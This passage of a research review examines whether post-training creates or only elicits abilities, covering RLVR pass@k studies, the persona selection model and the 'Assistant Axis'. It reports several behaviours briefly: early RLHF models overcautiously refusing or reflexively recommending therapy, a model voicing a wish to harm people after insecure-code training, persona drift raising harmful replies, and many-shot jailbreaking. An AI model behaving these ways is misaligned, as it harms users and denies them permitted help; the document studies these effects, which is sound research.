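Their evidence shows that a handful of examples doesn't bring a model to its best performance. It is weaker evidence that tuning creates new abilities, because an existing ability might also take thousands of examples to bring out reliably. The researchers didn't check how many of the newly solved problems the base model could already solve if given many tries. Still, *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that fine-tuning on good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself.

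Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether models could learn new facts. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on direct questions about 100 news events, one for each event, all from after its pretraining data ended. The model then correctly answered 37% of questions that required combining the new fact with an older one, such as naming the father of the singer with the year's most streamed song. A copy that had first practised multi-step reasoning answered 55% correctly. When the researchers put the news in the prompt instead, the original model scored 34% and the practised copy 71%. The practice had therefore made the model better at using information that was not in its pretraining data.

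### Counting in bits

Part of this dispute is about how little tuning counts as "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed measuring it in bits. Let θ be a model's weights, which a program P can use without adding to its own length. The task complexity at a target score δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target:

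C(δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ δ }

A program that solved 90% of grade-school mathematics problems without a language model would presumably be very long, since it would need code to interpret English and plan calculations. A program that could use a pretrained model might be only a little longer than a prompt. Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate the hypothesis in these terms, as the claim that access to a pretrained model makes many complex, useful tasks simple.

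Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the researchers searched for short programs of three kinds. Some contain a prompt, others contain training examples and the code to fine-tune on them, and others store changes to the model's weights. The length includes the Python script and its data but not standard software libraries. The programs compress text using the model's predictions, so a token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. A token that the model gives a 50% chance takes one bit, and one with a one-in-a-thousand chance takes about ten. Most stored weights take 16 bits each.

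With an empty prompt, the three pretrained models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. The Python script took up well over half of that length, which left at most about 1,500 bits for anything specific to mathematics. A program of 3,992 bits also raised Olmo 3 7B's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on a standard 100-point scale.

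Raising Olmo 3 32B's GSM8K score by another six points, to 78.4%, took a program of about 151 kilobytes, more than 250 times the size of the first. Much larger programs brought no substantial gain. This pattern fits both sides of the argument. Zhou and colleagues could get good results from very little tuning, while Raghavendra and colleagues could see scores rise with every increase in data, because they were looking at different target scores.

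### Before and after post-training

Vergara-Browne and colleagues next compared pretrained and post-trained versions of Olmo 3 7B and SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. The pretrained Olmo needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K, 67.6%, and one of about 25 million bits to reach its best on IFEval, 68.5%. For the post-trained models, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits hardly changed the score. A short prompt is therefore enough to get nearly the best performance from the post-trained model, whereas the pretrained one needs a training run.

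Post-training made SmolLM3's ability on these benchmarks much easier to reach, and it also raised the best score anyone found, from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. T is therefore −24.4 and −20.9 points, even after a search that went far beyond prompting. If easier access were the only effect, the two versions would have done equally well once each had its best program.

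The higher scores are hard to attribute to new ability, let alone to alignment. The post-training data for both models included material from the training sets for GSM8K and IFEval, so the models had already been trained on tasks like those in the tests. The "pretrained" versions also appear to predate midtraining. That stage used 3.2 trillion tokens for SmolLM3 and sharply raised Olmo 3 7B's mathematics scores before post-training began.

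The lengths are also only upper limits, and some are probably far too high. The best program for the pretrained SmolLM3 on GSM8K was about 50 billion bits long, roughly the size of all its weights. The training data compresses to about 30 million bits, so a program that stored the data and repeated the training could in principle be more than a thousand times shorter. A better search might also find programs that raise the pretrained models' best scores and shrink the gap.

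A skill that a short program can reach may still have taken a lot of learning. The post-training of the Olmo 3 models used about 45 billion tokens, none of which count towards the length of a program that starts from the finished weights. The definition also doesn't limit how long a program may run, so a few lines of code could train a model for months on problems that a computer generates and checks. The skill would then need only a short program to reach from the original weights, even if the model couldn't solve any of those problems before training.

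## Whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve new problems

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains skills such as mathematics and programming. It isn't alignment training, so its gains aren't direct evidence of an alignment bonus. It is still relevant here because a program can check every answer, which has let researchers test with unusual precision whether post-training gives a model new abilities or makes existing ones easier to elicit.

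In a common form of RLVR, the model writes a group of solutions to each problem, often eight. A program gives each solution a reward r of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Each solution then gets an "advantage":

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ

Here r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight solutions are wrong, none is better than the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem. This is a reason to suspect that RLVR mainly helps with problems the model can already solve occasionally.

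### Where the base model catches up

Researchers have tested this suspicion with pass@k because a base model that solves fewer problems than the trained model in one try can solve more when both get many tries. For example, suppose a trained model always solves 60% of the problems on a test and never solves the rest. A base model with a 5% chance of solving each problem on each try would, on average, overtake it at the 18th try and solve 99.4% of the problems within 100 tries.

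Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a similar crossover in real models. They compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with versions trained by RLVR. The six mathematics benchmarks ranged from grade-school problems to AIME 2024, a competition with 30 hard problems. The trained models solved more problems with one try, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of tries. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model was about nine points ahead with 128 tries. The results for programming and visual mathematics were similar, although the models used in those tests had been through instruction tuning before RLVR.

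Longer training made the pattern stronger. Before one run, the model scored 9.9% at pass@1 and 67.2% at pass@256 on the training problems. After 150 steps it scored 26.1% and 66.3%, and after 450 steps, 42.5% and 64.3%. The base models did well with many tries even though Yue and colleagues gave them no worked examples, and base models usually do worse without them.

With so many tries, though, a model can get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses, the largest number of tries in the study, would include the right answer about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those a model solved in fewer than 5% of tries. On grade-school mathematics, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME, after removing problems that were easy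 to guess, they found valid reasoning for five of six, leaving out one unclear case. Guessing is a less plausible explanation in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests.

The trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 of the AIME problems at least once, and all 19 were among the 23 that its base model solved. However, the base model doesn't always do better. When the researchers trained the base model with six different algorithms, all six versions scored 0.2 to 1.2 points higher than it did on a set of 500 mathematics problems, with 256 tries at each problem.

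A model trained on DeepSeek R1's written reasoning did better than its base model at every number of tries, so pass@k can detect when training broadens a model's abilities. This result also supports the idea that Olmo 3 may have learned new methods by imitating other models' reasoning, not just gained better access to old ones.

*Reachability Is Not Realization* (2026) reports an even larger loss. RLVR raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 55.0% to 69.7% on 300 questions, but the share of questions with at least one correct answer in 200 samples fell from 96.0% to 82.7%. The paper also compares a base model with a fully post-trained version, which is closer to the usual alignment-tax comparison. Accuracy fell from 72.0% to 68.7%, and the share of questions with at least one correct answer in 64 samples fell from 83.3% to 82.7%. These changes are too small to mean much with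 only 150 questions, but neither measure improved.

### Losses that hide gains

A model's pass@256 can fall even when it has learned to solve new problems, because it may have lost the ability to solve others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that this happens. If a model solves a problem in one of every eight tries on average, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries is already almost 100%. More training on that problem can barely improve pass@256, but it further concentrates the model on the solutions it already produces most often, and rarer solutions that other problems need may disappear.

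In their main experiment, on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, most of the later training was of this kind. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Some of the apparent gains could be luck, since a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time. Chen and colleagues analysed this sampling noise separately.

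They also trained a model only on problems it had just failed eight times out of eight. They gave wrong answers a reward of −1 instead of comparing each solution with the group's average, so the model could learn to avoid its failed attempts even without a success to copy. Its pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks.

A refined version of this method matched or beat the base model at pass@256 on all four benchmarks. But the gains were at most 0.4 points on three of them, and the ten-point gain on the fourth, AIME 2025, amounts to three problems. This is good evidence that RLVR doesn't have to reduce the range of problems a model can solve, but weaker evidence that it greatly expands that range.

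The effect also depends on what training came before. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on grade-school mathematics. It left the model's general abilities almost unchanged, whereas supervised fine-tuning lowered them by four to eight points. ProRL (2025) also challenges Yue and colleagues' conclusion, reporting that prolonged, carefully controlled reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. Longer training can't be enough by itself, because it lowered pass@256 in both Yue and colleagues' and Chen and colleagues' experiments.

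### Combining skills the model already has

Ordinary benchmarks make it hard to tell whether a skill is new, because pretraining may have included similar problems. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this by inventing tasks. They separately taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 25 functions that change a string of text, each with a meaningless name. For example, "func_16" deletes repeated neighbouring letters, turning "aabc" into "abc". They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on problems that applied two functions in a row, rewarding only the correct final answer. The test problems used functions that had not appeared in the reinforcement learning stage.

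Accuracy on problems with three functions rose from 5% to about 30%, and on problems with four functions from 1% to 15%. Reinforcement learning on single functions left both accuracies close to zero. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions to two-function problems never raised accuracy on three-function problems above 2.6%.

The pass@k results explain part of the disagreement with Yue and colleagues. On problems with one or two functions, the trained model's lead shrank as the number of tries grew. On harder problems, the lead widened. With five functions, it grew from four points at one try to about 25 at 1,024. Averaging over easy and hard problems can hide this kind of learning, an effect Yuan and colleagues call the "reranking illusion". The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning on the string problems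 alone, a model that knew the basics of Countdown went from 17% to 35% on three-number puzzles.

Other attempts to teach models to combine skills have had mixed results. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained on two mathematical skills separately mostly failed when a problem needed both. Yuan and colleagues would expect this, because nothing in that training rewarded combining skills. That explanation doesn't fit the results of *Select and Improve* (2026), in which the model practised on problems with three to five parts. The model improved a great deal if it had first seen worked examples with two parts, but otherwise not at all. Without the examples, it may never have solved a whole problem, and so never earned a reward. By contrast, the model in Yuan and colleagues' experiment could solve some two-function problems before it practised them.

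### Gains with a teacher's help

One way to get past problems that earn no reward is to show the model how to solve a few of them. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, did this in three rounds. In each round, the researchers first had the model try every training problem 256 times to find the limits of what it could solve. A teacher then supplied written reasoning for 20 problems, ten that the model rarely solved and ten that it hadn't solved. The model was fine-tuned on this reasoning, then trained with reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty.

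Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Of the 538 test problems that the starting models had failed in all 256 attempts, 226 became solvable, but the models could no longer solve 38 problems that they could solve before. The main comparison doesn't separate the effect of the teacher from that of the reinforcement learning. The teacher showed the model reasoning it had not found by itself, so the result isn't evidence that RLVR alone would have found it.

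Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. A model trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning scored 15.2% on a set of 500 mathematics problems with one try, while an older instruction-tuned Qwen model scored 49.8%. A limit on answer length or strict scoring may have lowered the first model's score, in which case some of its later gain came from finishing its answers or formatting them as expected. For one model, Qwen3-8B, ordinary RLVR did better than the new method on two of three benchmarks and raised pass@256 on all three.

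### Defining a new ability

The dispute is partly about how often a model must succeed at a task to count as able to do it. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* proposes an answer based on a model's "accessible support", meaning everything it can produce in practice with a limited budget for sampling and training. The paper calls post-training elicitation if it makes behaviour already in this set more likely, and creation if it adds behaviour to the set.

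The distinction comes from the mathematics of training with a drift penalty. If training maximises the reward R minus a penalty of strength β for moving away from the base model, the best possible result is

q(y | x) = p(y | x) · exp[ R(x, y) / β ] / Z(x)

Here p is the base model's probability of response y to prompt x, q is the new probability, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose β is 0.1, and response A earns one point more than response B but starts out 10,000 times less likely. Training multiplies A's odds against B by e^10, or about 22,000, so A ends up roughly twice as likely as B. A model can therefore make a large, sudden improvement just by reweighting responses it could already write.

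A response with a probability of zero would stay at zero, but language models give almost every possible text a probability slightly above zero. The definition therefore needs a practical limit, and the answer depends on it. The same training could count as creating a capability if the limit is 100 tries and as eliciting one if it is a million. The paper acknowledges this and says that anyone who claims a new capability should explain where it came from, such as search, tools or new information. By that standard, the teacher's reasoning is an obvious source for some of Cai and colleagues' gains.

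Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, adds a second measurement. The first is how often the base model produces a whole correct solution, estimated with pass@k. The second is how reliably it can carry out each component skill when told which one to use. Together they give three regimes:

- **Amplification:** the model has the component skills and sometimes solves the whole problem. Reinforcement learning can make those successes more frequent.
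- **Composition-limited:** the model has the component skills but rarely or never puts them together. Reinforcement learning can help if the model succeeds often enough to earn some reward.
- **Acquisition-limited:** the model lacks at least one component skill and needs other training first.

Yue and colleagues' results fit the first regime, and Yuan and colleagues' results fit the second. If a model solves whole problems but fails on their supposed components, Qu treats this as a sign that the researcher has broken the problems down wrongly or that the model is using a shortcut.

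To test the idea, Qu trained three small models on two operations. F moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. Each test problem required two to four operations, including both F and G. The models had different supervised training and then identical reinforcement learning, with a reward only if every step was right. These are the pass@64 scores before and after reinforcement learning:

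| Supervised training | Qwen3 1.7B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 50.0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 18.0% → 48.2% | 63.3% → 99.1% | 7.3% → 32.2% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 89.3% → 100% | 98.7% → 99.8% | 53.3% → 97.1% |
| F only, then 300 combinations | 3.3% → 37.6% | 2.0% → 24.2% | 9.3% → 55.1% |

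The two Qwen models knew both operations, but that was not enough for them to improve. Gemma improved because it had a few successes to learn from. Before training, it had failed every test problem but had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries.

Whole solutions predicted the results much better than component skills did. The models in the last row almost always failed at G alone, but they sometimes used it correctly in combinations, and reinforcement learning built on those successes. Qu acknowledges that the experiment hasn't shown that measuring component skills improves the predictions. The models and tasks were also tiny, and real mathematics problems are much harder to break into parts that people agree on.

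### Preference and safety training

These results can't be applied directly to preference training, because measuring pass@k requires a way to recognise a correct answer. The nearest substitute is to sample many replies and have a preference model choose one, as Anthropic did with 64 replies in 2022. But with enough replies, the chosen one may score highest because of a flaw in the preference model. Anthropic's coding test gives another reason for caution, because a better prompt closed a gap that remained after 100 tries.

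In theory, the reweighting formula applies to RLHF with a drift penalty. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* suggests that much of instruction following, formatting and style is elicitation, since base models can already produce such behaviour. This is plausible, but the paper supports it with an argument rather than experiments. It is also less convincing when the preferred responses come from a stronger model, as they did for Olmo 3, because those responses can teach the model new methods.

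Any capable base model can write a refusal, so safety training mainly has to make the model refuse every time it should. If a model complies with a harmful request 1% of the time, someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting an answer. Narrowing a model's range of responses can hurt in mathematics, where one success in 256 tries is enough, but it may be what a developer wants in safety training.

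For most users, a model that solves a problem once in a million samples has the ability only in a very weak sense. Yue and colleagues note that even random text would eventually include a correct solution, and Yuan and colleagues note that any reasonable model would in theory score 100% with unlimited tries. A mathematician with a program that checks proofs might be able to use one success in a million. Someone asking for medical advice can't read a million answers and would have no reliable way to pick the right one. Training that makes the right answer come first helps that person, even if the base model could already have produced it.

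## Post-training as the choice of a competent persona

Post-training might make a model answer correctly more often without teaching it anything new. Experts, students, cranks and people in a hurry all wrote parts of the pretraining text, and a base model learns to predict what each would write, including their mistakes. On this hypothesis, the base model can imitate many personas, meaning kinds of speaker or writer with their typical knowledge, care and manner. Post-training then gets it to imitate a careful, knowledgeable one nearly all the time.

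Take an invented base model that imitates two kinds of writer. Careful writers answer 90% of questions correctly and careless ones 40%. If w is the weight the model gives to careful writers, its accuracy is

0.9w + 0.4(1 − w)

With w at 30%, the base model scores 55%. If post-training raises w to 90%, the model scores 85%, so T is −30 points, though neither kind of writer has become more accurate. Selection alone can never raise this model's score above 90%.

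A prompt can also shift the weight. A careful writer is 0.9/0.4 = 2.25 times as likely as a careless one to give a correct answer, so by Bayes's rule each correct worked example multiplies the odds on careful writers by 2.25. Four examples raise the base model's w from 30% to about 92% and its accuracy to 86%. This would explain why a few worked examples so often removed most of a base model's disadvantage. However, examples also clarify the task and the answer format, which could help without any change of persona.

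### From modelling authors to selecting a persona

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued that a language model has to infer what kind of author wrote a text in order to predict the next word. He illustrated this with a toy encyclopedia in which some authors believed one set of statements, some believed another, and the rest believed both sets, including the statements that contradicted each other. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without labeling their authors. About two-thirds of the articles it generated were consistent with one of the two coherent types of author. A simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state partway through an article with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in a state typical of the first type, 89% of its output matched that type's beliefs.

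He also discussed an experiment on real base models, using the TruthfulQA test of common misconceptions. With a neutral prompt, about 38% of the answers were truthful. A prompt that presented the answers as the careful work of a "Professor Smith" raised this to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it below 20%. None of the prompts contained facts about the test questions, so the model must already have had the extra correct answers available.

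Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the fullest version of the idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. They credit the idea to others, including Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus, who described language models as simulators in 2022. On janus's account, a model relates to its characters roughly as the laws of physics relate to physical objects. A more powerful simulator can still simulate a fool, so making a base model larger won't by itself stop it from writing bad answers where they are the likely continuation of the text.

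Marks and colleagues start from a distribution over personas, which the model learns in pretraining. It includes competing hypotheses about "the Assistant", the character whose lines the model writes in a conversation with a user. The Assistant might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example then serves as evidence. If the example pairs prompt x with reply y, training gives more weight to the hypotheses that predict y and less to those that predict something else. If training followed Bayes's rule exactly, the result would be

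P(persona | x, y) ∝ P(persona) · P(y | x, persona)

Marks and colleagues think this exact version is somewhat too strong for the evidence. In their looser version, post-training leaves a distribution over Assistants, which a conversation can still shift. In their view, the Assistant's traits largely determine how the finished system behaves.

They mostly discuss character, but they apply the idea to competence too. They argue that a base model that can write excellent code often doesn't, because excellent code isn't always the most probable continuation. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *The persona selection model*, describes post-training as establishing that the Assistant is "especially knowledgeable and helpful".

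The idea also suggests how alignment training itself could raise performance. Traits that go together in people tend to go together in text, so training a model to have one trait may also give it others. Marks and colleagues cite a model that began to express a wish to harm people after it was trained to write insecure code, and another that claimed the United States has 38 states after it was trained to use archaic bird names. If honest writers are also more accurate than average, training a model to be honest could make it more accurate. The insecure-code result supports this only indirectly, because it shows that training on bad work can worsen a model's character, which doesn't establish that training for good character improves its work.

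### Buggy code in the prompt

Programming is a good test of the hypothesis because a computer can check the results and public code contains many mistakes. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* reports an experiment with Codex, a family of OpenAI models with extra training on code. The researchers placed three other problems with solutions before each HumanEval problem. In one condition the solutions were correct, and in another each had a subtle bug, such as an off-by-one error. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap was wider for larger models. Telling the model to write correct code even if the previous code had bugs helped only a little.

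The researchers thought Codex could have written better code but continued in the style of the prompt. They considered confusion from the bugs unlikely to matter much, because the GitHub training data contained plenty of poor code and they had chosen a common sort of bug. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) calls this behaviour "unwanted imitation" and notes that larger models still wrote more correct code overall, so only the relative penalty for a buggy prompt grew. The larger relative penalty fits the persona hypothesis, since a better predictor should be better at inferring what kind of programmer wrote the prompt.

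Bai and colleagues found that when the prompt contained buggy code, their RLHF models did no better than the base code models they had started from, even after the researchers searched for the best sampling settings for each. This suggests that RLHF had not firmly fixed a competent persona in these models, since a model with such a persona ought to resist bad examples.

The two-writer example gives an idea of how firm a persona would have to be. A careless writer is six times as likely as a careful one to give a wrong answer, so three wrong examples divide the odds that the writer is careful by 216.

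| Starting weight on careful writers (invented figures) | Accuracy with no examples | After three correct examples | After three wrong examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 55% | 81% | 40% |
| 90% | 85% | 90% | 42% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 90% | 81% |

The model that starts at 90% is 30 points ahead of the one that starts at 30% when there are no examples, but only two points ahead after three wrong examples. Bai and colleagues' result looks like this case. A model that starts at 99.9% scores almost the same as the 90% model on ordinary prompts, but it would score far higher after bad ones.

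So the result counts against a firmly fixed competent persona, but not against the general idea that post-training selects a persona, since Marks and colleagues expect context to keep shifting it. They use the same reasoning to explain why a prompt with many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests can get a model to comply with another. But a theory compatible with either outcome gains little support from the one that occurred. Also, the crowd workers' feedback contained hardly any code, so it gave the models little evidence about how well the Assistant was supposed to program. Current models get a great deal of programming in post-training, so repeating the experiment on one of them and its base model would be a much better test.

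The mix of training data may not fully explain what a model writes. *Model See, Model Do* (2026) compares the bugs and fixes in code models' training data with the code the models write. The training data contained fewer bugs than fixes overall, yet the models tended to reproduce the bugs, even where the fix was more common. The paper suggests that these bugs may look natural to a model because they resemble mistakes programmers often make.

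### Telling a chat model that it is an expert

Many users begin a prompt with something like "You are an experienced lawyer", hoping for better answers. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested this with 162 personas, including occupations, relatives and friends. They asked models from four families 2,410 exam questions from MMLU. No persona significantly improved accuracy over using none, and some lowered it. Personas that matched the subject of the question did slightly better than those that didn't.

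Accuracy rose a good deal when the researchers picked the best persona for each question after seeing the results. But with 162 tries at each multiple-choice question, many of the right answers could be luck, for the same reason that pass@k rises with k. Their methods for picking a good persona in advance often did no better than choosing at random.

The personas affected the results, even though the average gain was zero. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator*, tested seven models with 162 personas and 30 rewordings of "a helpful assistant". Results varied more across the personas than across the rewordings for every model and dataset.

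More recent results are mixed. *Principled Personas* (2025) reports that expert personas often helped or made no difference and occasionally did harm, while irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, frequently lowered performance. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found a clearer split between kinds of task:

| Measure | No persona | With a persona |
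|---|---|---|
| MMLU, very short expert description | 71.6% | 68.0% |
| MMLU, long expert description | 71.6% | 66.3% |
| Jailbreak attempts refused, long "Safety Monitor" description | 53.2% | 70.9% |

On MT-Bench's open-ended questions, expert personas raised scores for extracting information by 0.65 points out of 10 and for science and engineering by 0.60, but lowered scores for programming by 0.65. When asked for the chance of rolling a total of at least three with two dice, one model correctly answered 35/36 without a persona but miscounted the outcomes with a mathematician's persona. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona prompt strengthens habits learned in instruction tuning, such as keeping to a format and refusing requests, and interferes with recalling facts from pretraining.

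Every model that Zheng and colleagues tested had already been through instruction tuning, so these results are weaker evidence against the hypothesis than they first seem. If tuning has already put most of the weight on competent writers, a prompt can add little. In the invented example, raising w from 30% to 90% adds 30 points, while raising it from 90% to 99% adds only 4.5. Selection therefore predicts a small gain, which could easily be mistaken for no gain.

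The same null result would occur if personas affected only style, not accuracy. The Professor Smith prompt, which raised truthful answers by 20 points, is some evidence against that, since it worked on a model with no post-training. But the prompt also included sample truthful answers, and TruthfulQA mainly rewards avoiding popular myths. A cleaner experiment would be to give identical expert prompts to a base model and its tuned version and check whether the base model gains more.

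The three to five points that Hu and colleagues' models lost on MMLU are harder to reconcile with the selection of a competent persona than a null result is. The loss may arise because announcing expertise is poor evidence of it. Textbooks rarely open by telling their authors that they are experts, so telling a model that it is an expert may lead it to imitate fiction, advertising or role-play more than expert writing.

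### Evidence from inside the networks

If post-training selects among existing personas, the post-trained model should represent the Assistant in much the same way that the base model represents characters in text. Researchers study these representations with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into "features", each active for a particular concept. Marks and colleagues report that an autoencoder trained on a base model usually works well on the post-trained version too. Features for traits such as sarcasm or secrecy are active when people show those traits in ordinary text, and strengthening one makes the Assistant show that trait.

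Some features appear only after post-training, and they often concern refusals, the model's own emotions or false claims by the user. In one study that Marks and colleagues cite, fewer than 1% of features were new. They warn that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case current methods would overstate how much carries over.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied where the Assistant sits among other personas. They had three tuned models, with 27 billion to 70 billion parameters, play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost and a jester, and averaged the network's activations over the answers for each role. They then subtracted the average for all the roles from the average for the model's default manner. The difference is a direction in activation space, the Assistant Axis. Reviewers, analysts and consultants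 lay towards the Assistant's end, and bards, ghosts and hermits lay towards the other.

To see whether this direction existed before post-training, Lu and colleagues took it from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the corresponding base models. The base models then completed sentences such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". With the direction added, they wrote more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful, and wrote less often about a religious purpose. Lu and colleagues concluded that the Assistant mainly inherits from helpful human characters that the base model could already portray, and picks up other associations, such as being an AI, in post-training.

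Further experiments by Lu and colleagues suggest that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant. Models stayed close to the Assistant's end of the axis in conversations about coding, but drifted away when users discussed emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. As they drifted, harmful replies became more likely. This weak attachment is consistent with the effect of buggy prompts on Bai and colleagues' models.

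They could limit the drift by setting a floor. If h is the network's activity at some layer, v is the axis and τ is the lowest position allowed along it, the correction is

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position along the axis. The correction is zero when this position is above the floor τ, and moves the activity back up to τ when it is below. This cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a dangerous role. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, grade-school mathematics and emotional intelligence hardly changed.

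This is good evidence that post-training draws on existing characters, but the axis seems to concern character much more than skill. If it reflected much competence, holding models near the Assistant's end should have raised their benchmark scores by more than the slight gains seen in some settings. The test is not decisive, because benchmark questions are the kind of bounded task that keeps a model in its usual role anyway. Lu and colleagues checked how the base models described themselves, but not whether their answers to factual or mathematical questions improved, which would have directly tested for a competent persona.

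### What would count against it

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. Anthropic leaves open whether post-training might also instil goals that belong to no persona, and whether longer post-training might make models less like personas. Developers greatly expanded post-training during 2025, and Marks and colleagues did not get the impression that their account had become a worse guide, though this is an impression rather than a measurement.

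Both questions are about character and goals. The persona selection model is harder to refute on skill, because it allows post-training to teach new abilities. For example, no writer in the pretraining text knew the format Claude uses to call external tools, and Marks and colleagues explain this ability by saying the model learns that the Assistant knows the format. Almost any new skill could be described this way. The narrower claim that matters for the alignment tax is that gains in competence come from choosing among writers the base model could already imitate.

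A skill that no writer in the training text had would be clear evidence against that claim. Marks and colleagues cite work in which small pretrained models appear to have learned to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning, and other work in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes. The reinforcement learning experiments with invented string functions also suggest some real learning. But a base model can in principle exceed its writers without post-training. For example, a writer can produce a large number followed by its two prime factors by multiplying the primes, but a model that predicts the factors from the number has to find them. Researchers would therefore have to show that the base model also lacked the skill.

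A gain that no prompt could reproduce would also be evidence against the idea that post-training only selects a persona. SmolLM3's gain in grade-school mathematics may be an example, since Vergara-Browne and colleagues' search failed to reproduce it.

Some losses are equally hard to reconcile with the hypothesis. GPT-4's probabilities became less well calibrated after post-training, but a model imitating someone who is right 90% of the time should give that person's answers a probability of about 90%. In Khalil and Mourad's test, tuning made Gemma 3 27B worse at recalling the size of a lake. Choosing a more careful and knowledgeable writer to imitate should not have that effect, so post-training must have changed something else as well.

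## Methods that improve helpfulness and harmlessness together

If post-training selects a persona, training a model in one good trait might strengthen others. Helpfulness and harmlessness are a hard case for this idea, because the most helpful reply to a dangerous request is often the most harmful one. A model trained to avoid harm may also refuse requests that only look dangerous. Since 2022, Anthropic and OpenAI have developed several methods that reduce this conflict, though most of the evidence for them doesn't show a negative alignment tax.

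### The conflict in Anthropic's feedback data

Bai and colleagues measured the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in their 2022 study of RLHF. They trained preference models on sets of 42,000 comparisons, varying the share about harmlessness from none to all, and tested each model on both kinds of comparison. Models trained on only one goal did far worse on the other than random guessing, which would pick the better reply half the time. For example, a model that has learned only to reward helpfulness will tend to prefer the reply that gives more help with a bank robbery.

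Larger preference models learned both goals more easily, and the mix of data mattered less to them. The team also varied how heavily the harmlessness comparisons counted in the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

L_total = L_helpfulness + λ · L_harmlessness

Raising λ from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a 13-million-parameter model but by only 1.5% in a 52-billion-parameter one. Bai and colleagues suggested that larger models may be better at distinguishing reasonable requests from harmful ones, which would let them apply a different standard to each.

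Models can sometimes learn several goals without conflict. When comparisons from OpenAI's 2020 summarisation study were added to their training data, large preference models learned to judge summaries without getting worse at judging helpfulness and harmlessness.

The conflict also affected the assistants themselves. Some early RLHF models recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained these models too hard on harmlessness and not hard enough on helpfulness. A model only has to recognise harmful requests to score well on harmlessness, because a reply like "I can't answer that" works for almost all of them.

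The team's method of collecting data made this worse. Crowd workers had picked the more harmful reply at each turn, so their comparisons showed what a model should avoid but seldom what a good reply looks like. The team partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. They hoped that future models would explain why a request was harmful and try to talk the user out of it, an approach they compared to hostage negotiation.

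### A smaller tax or a negative one

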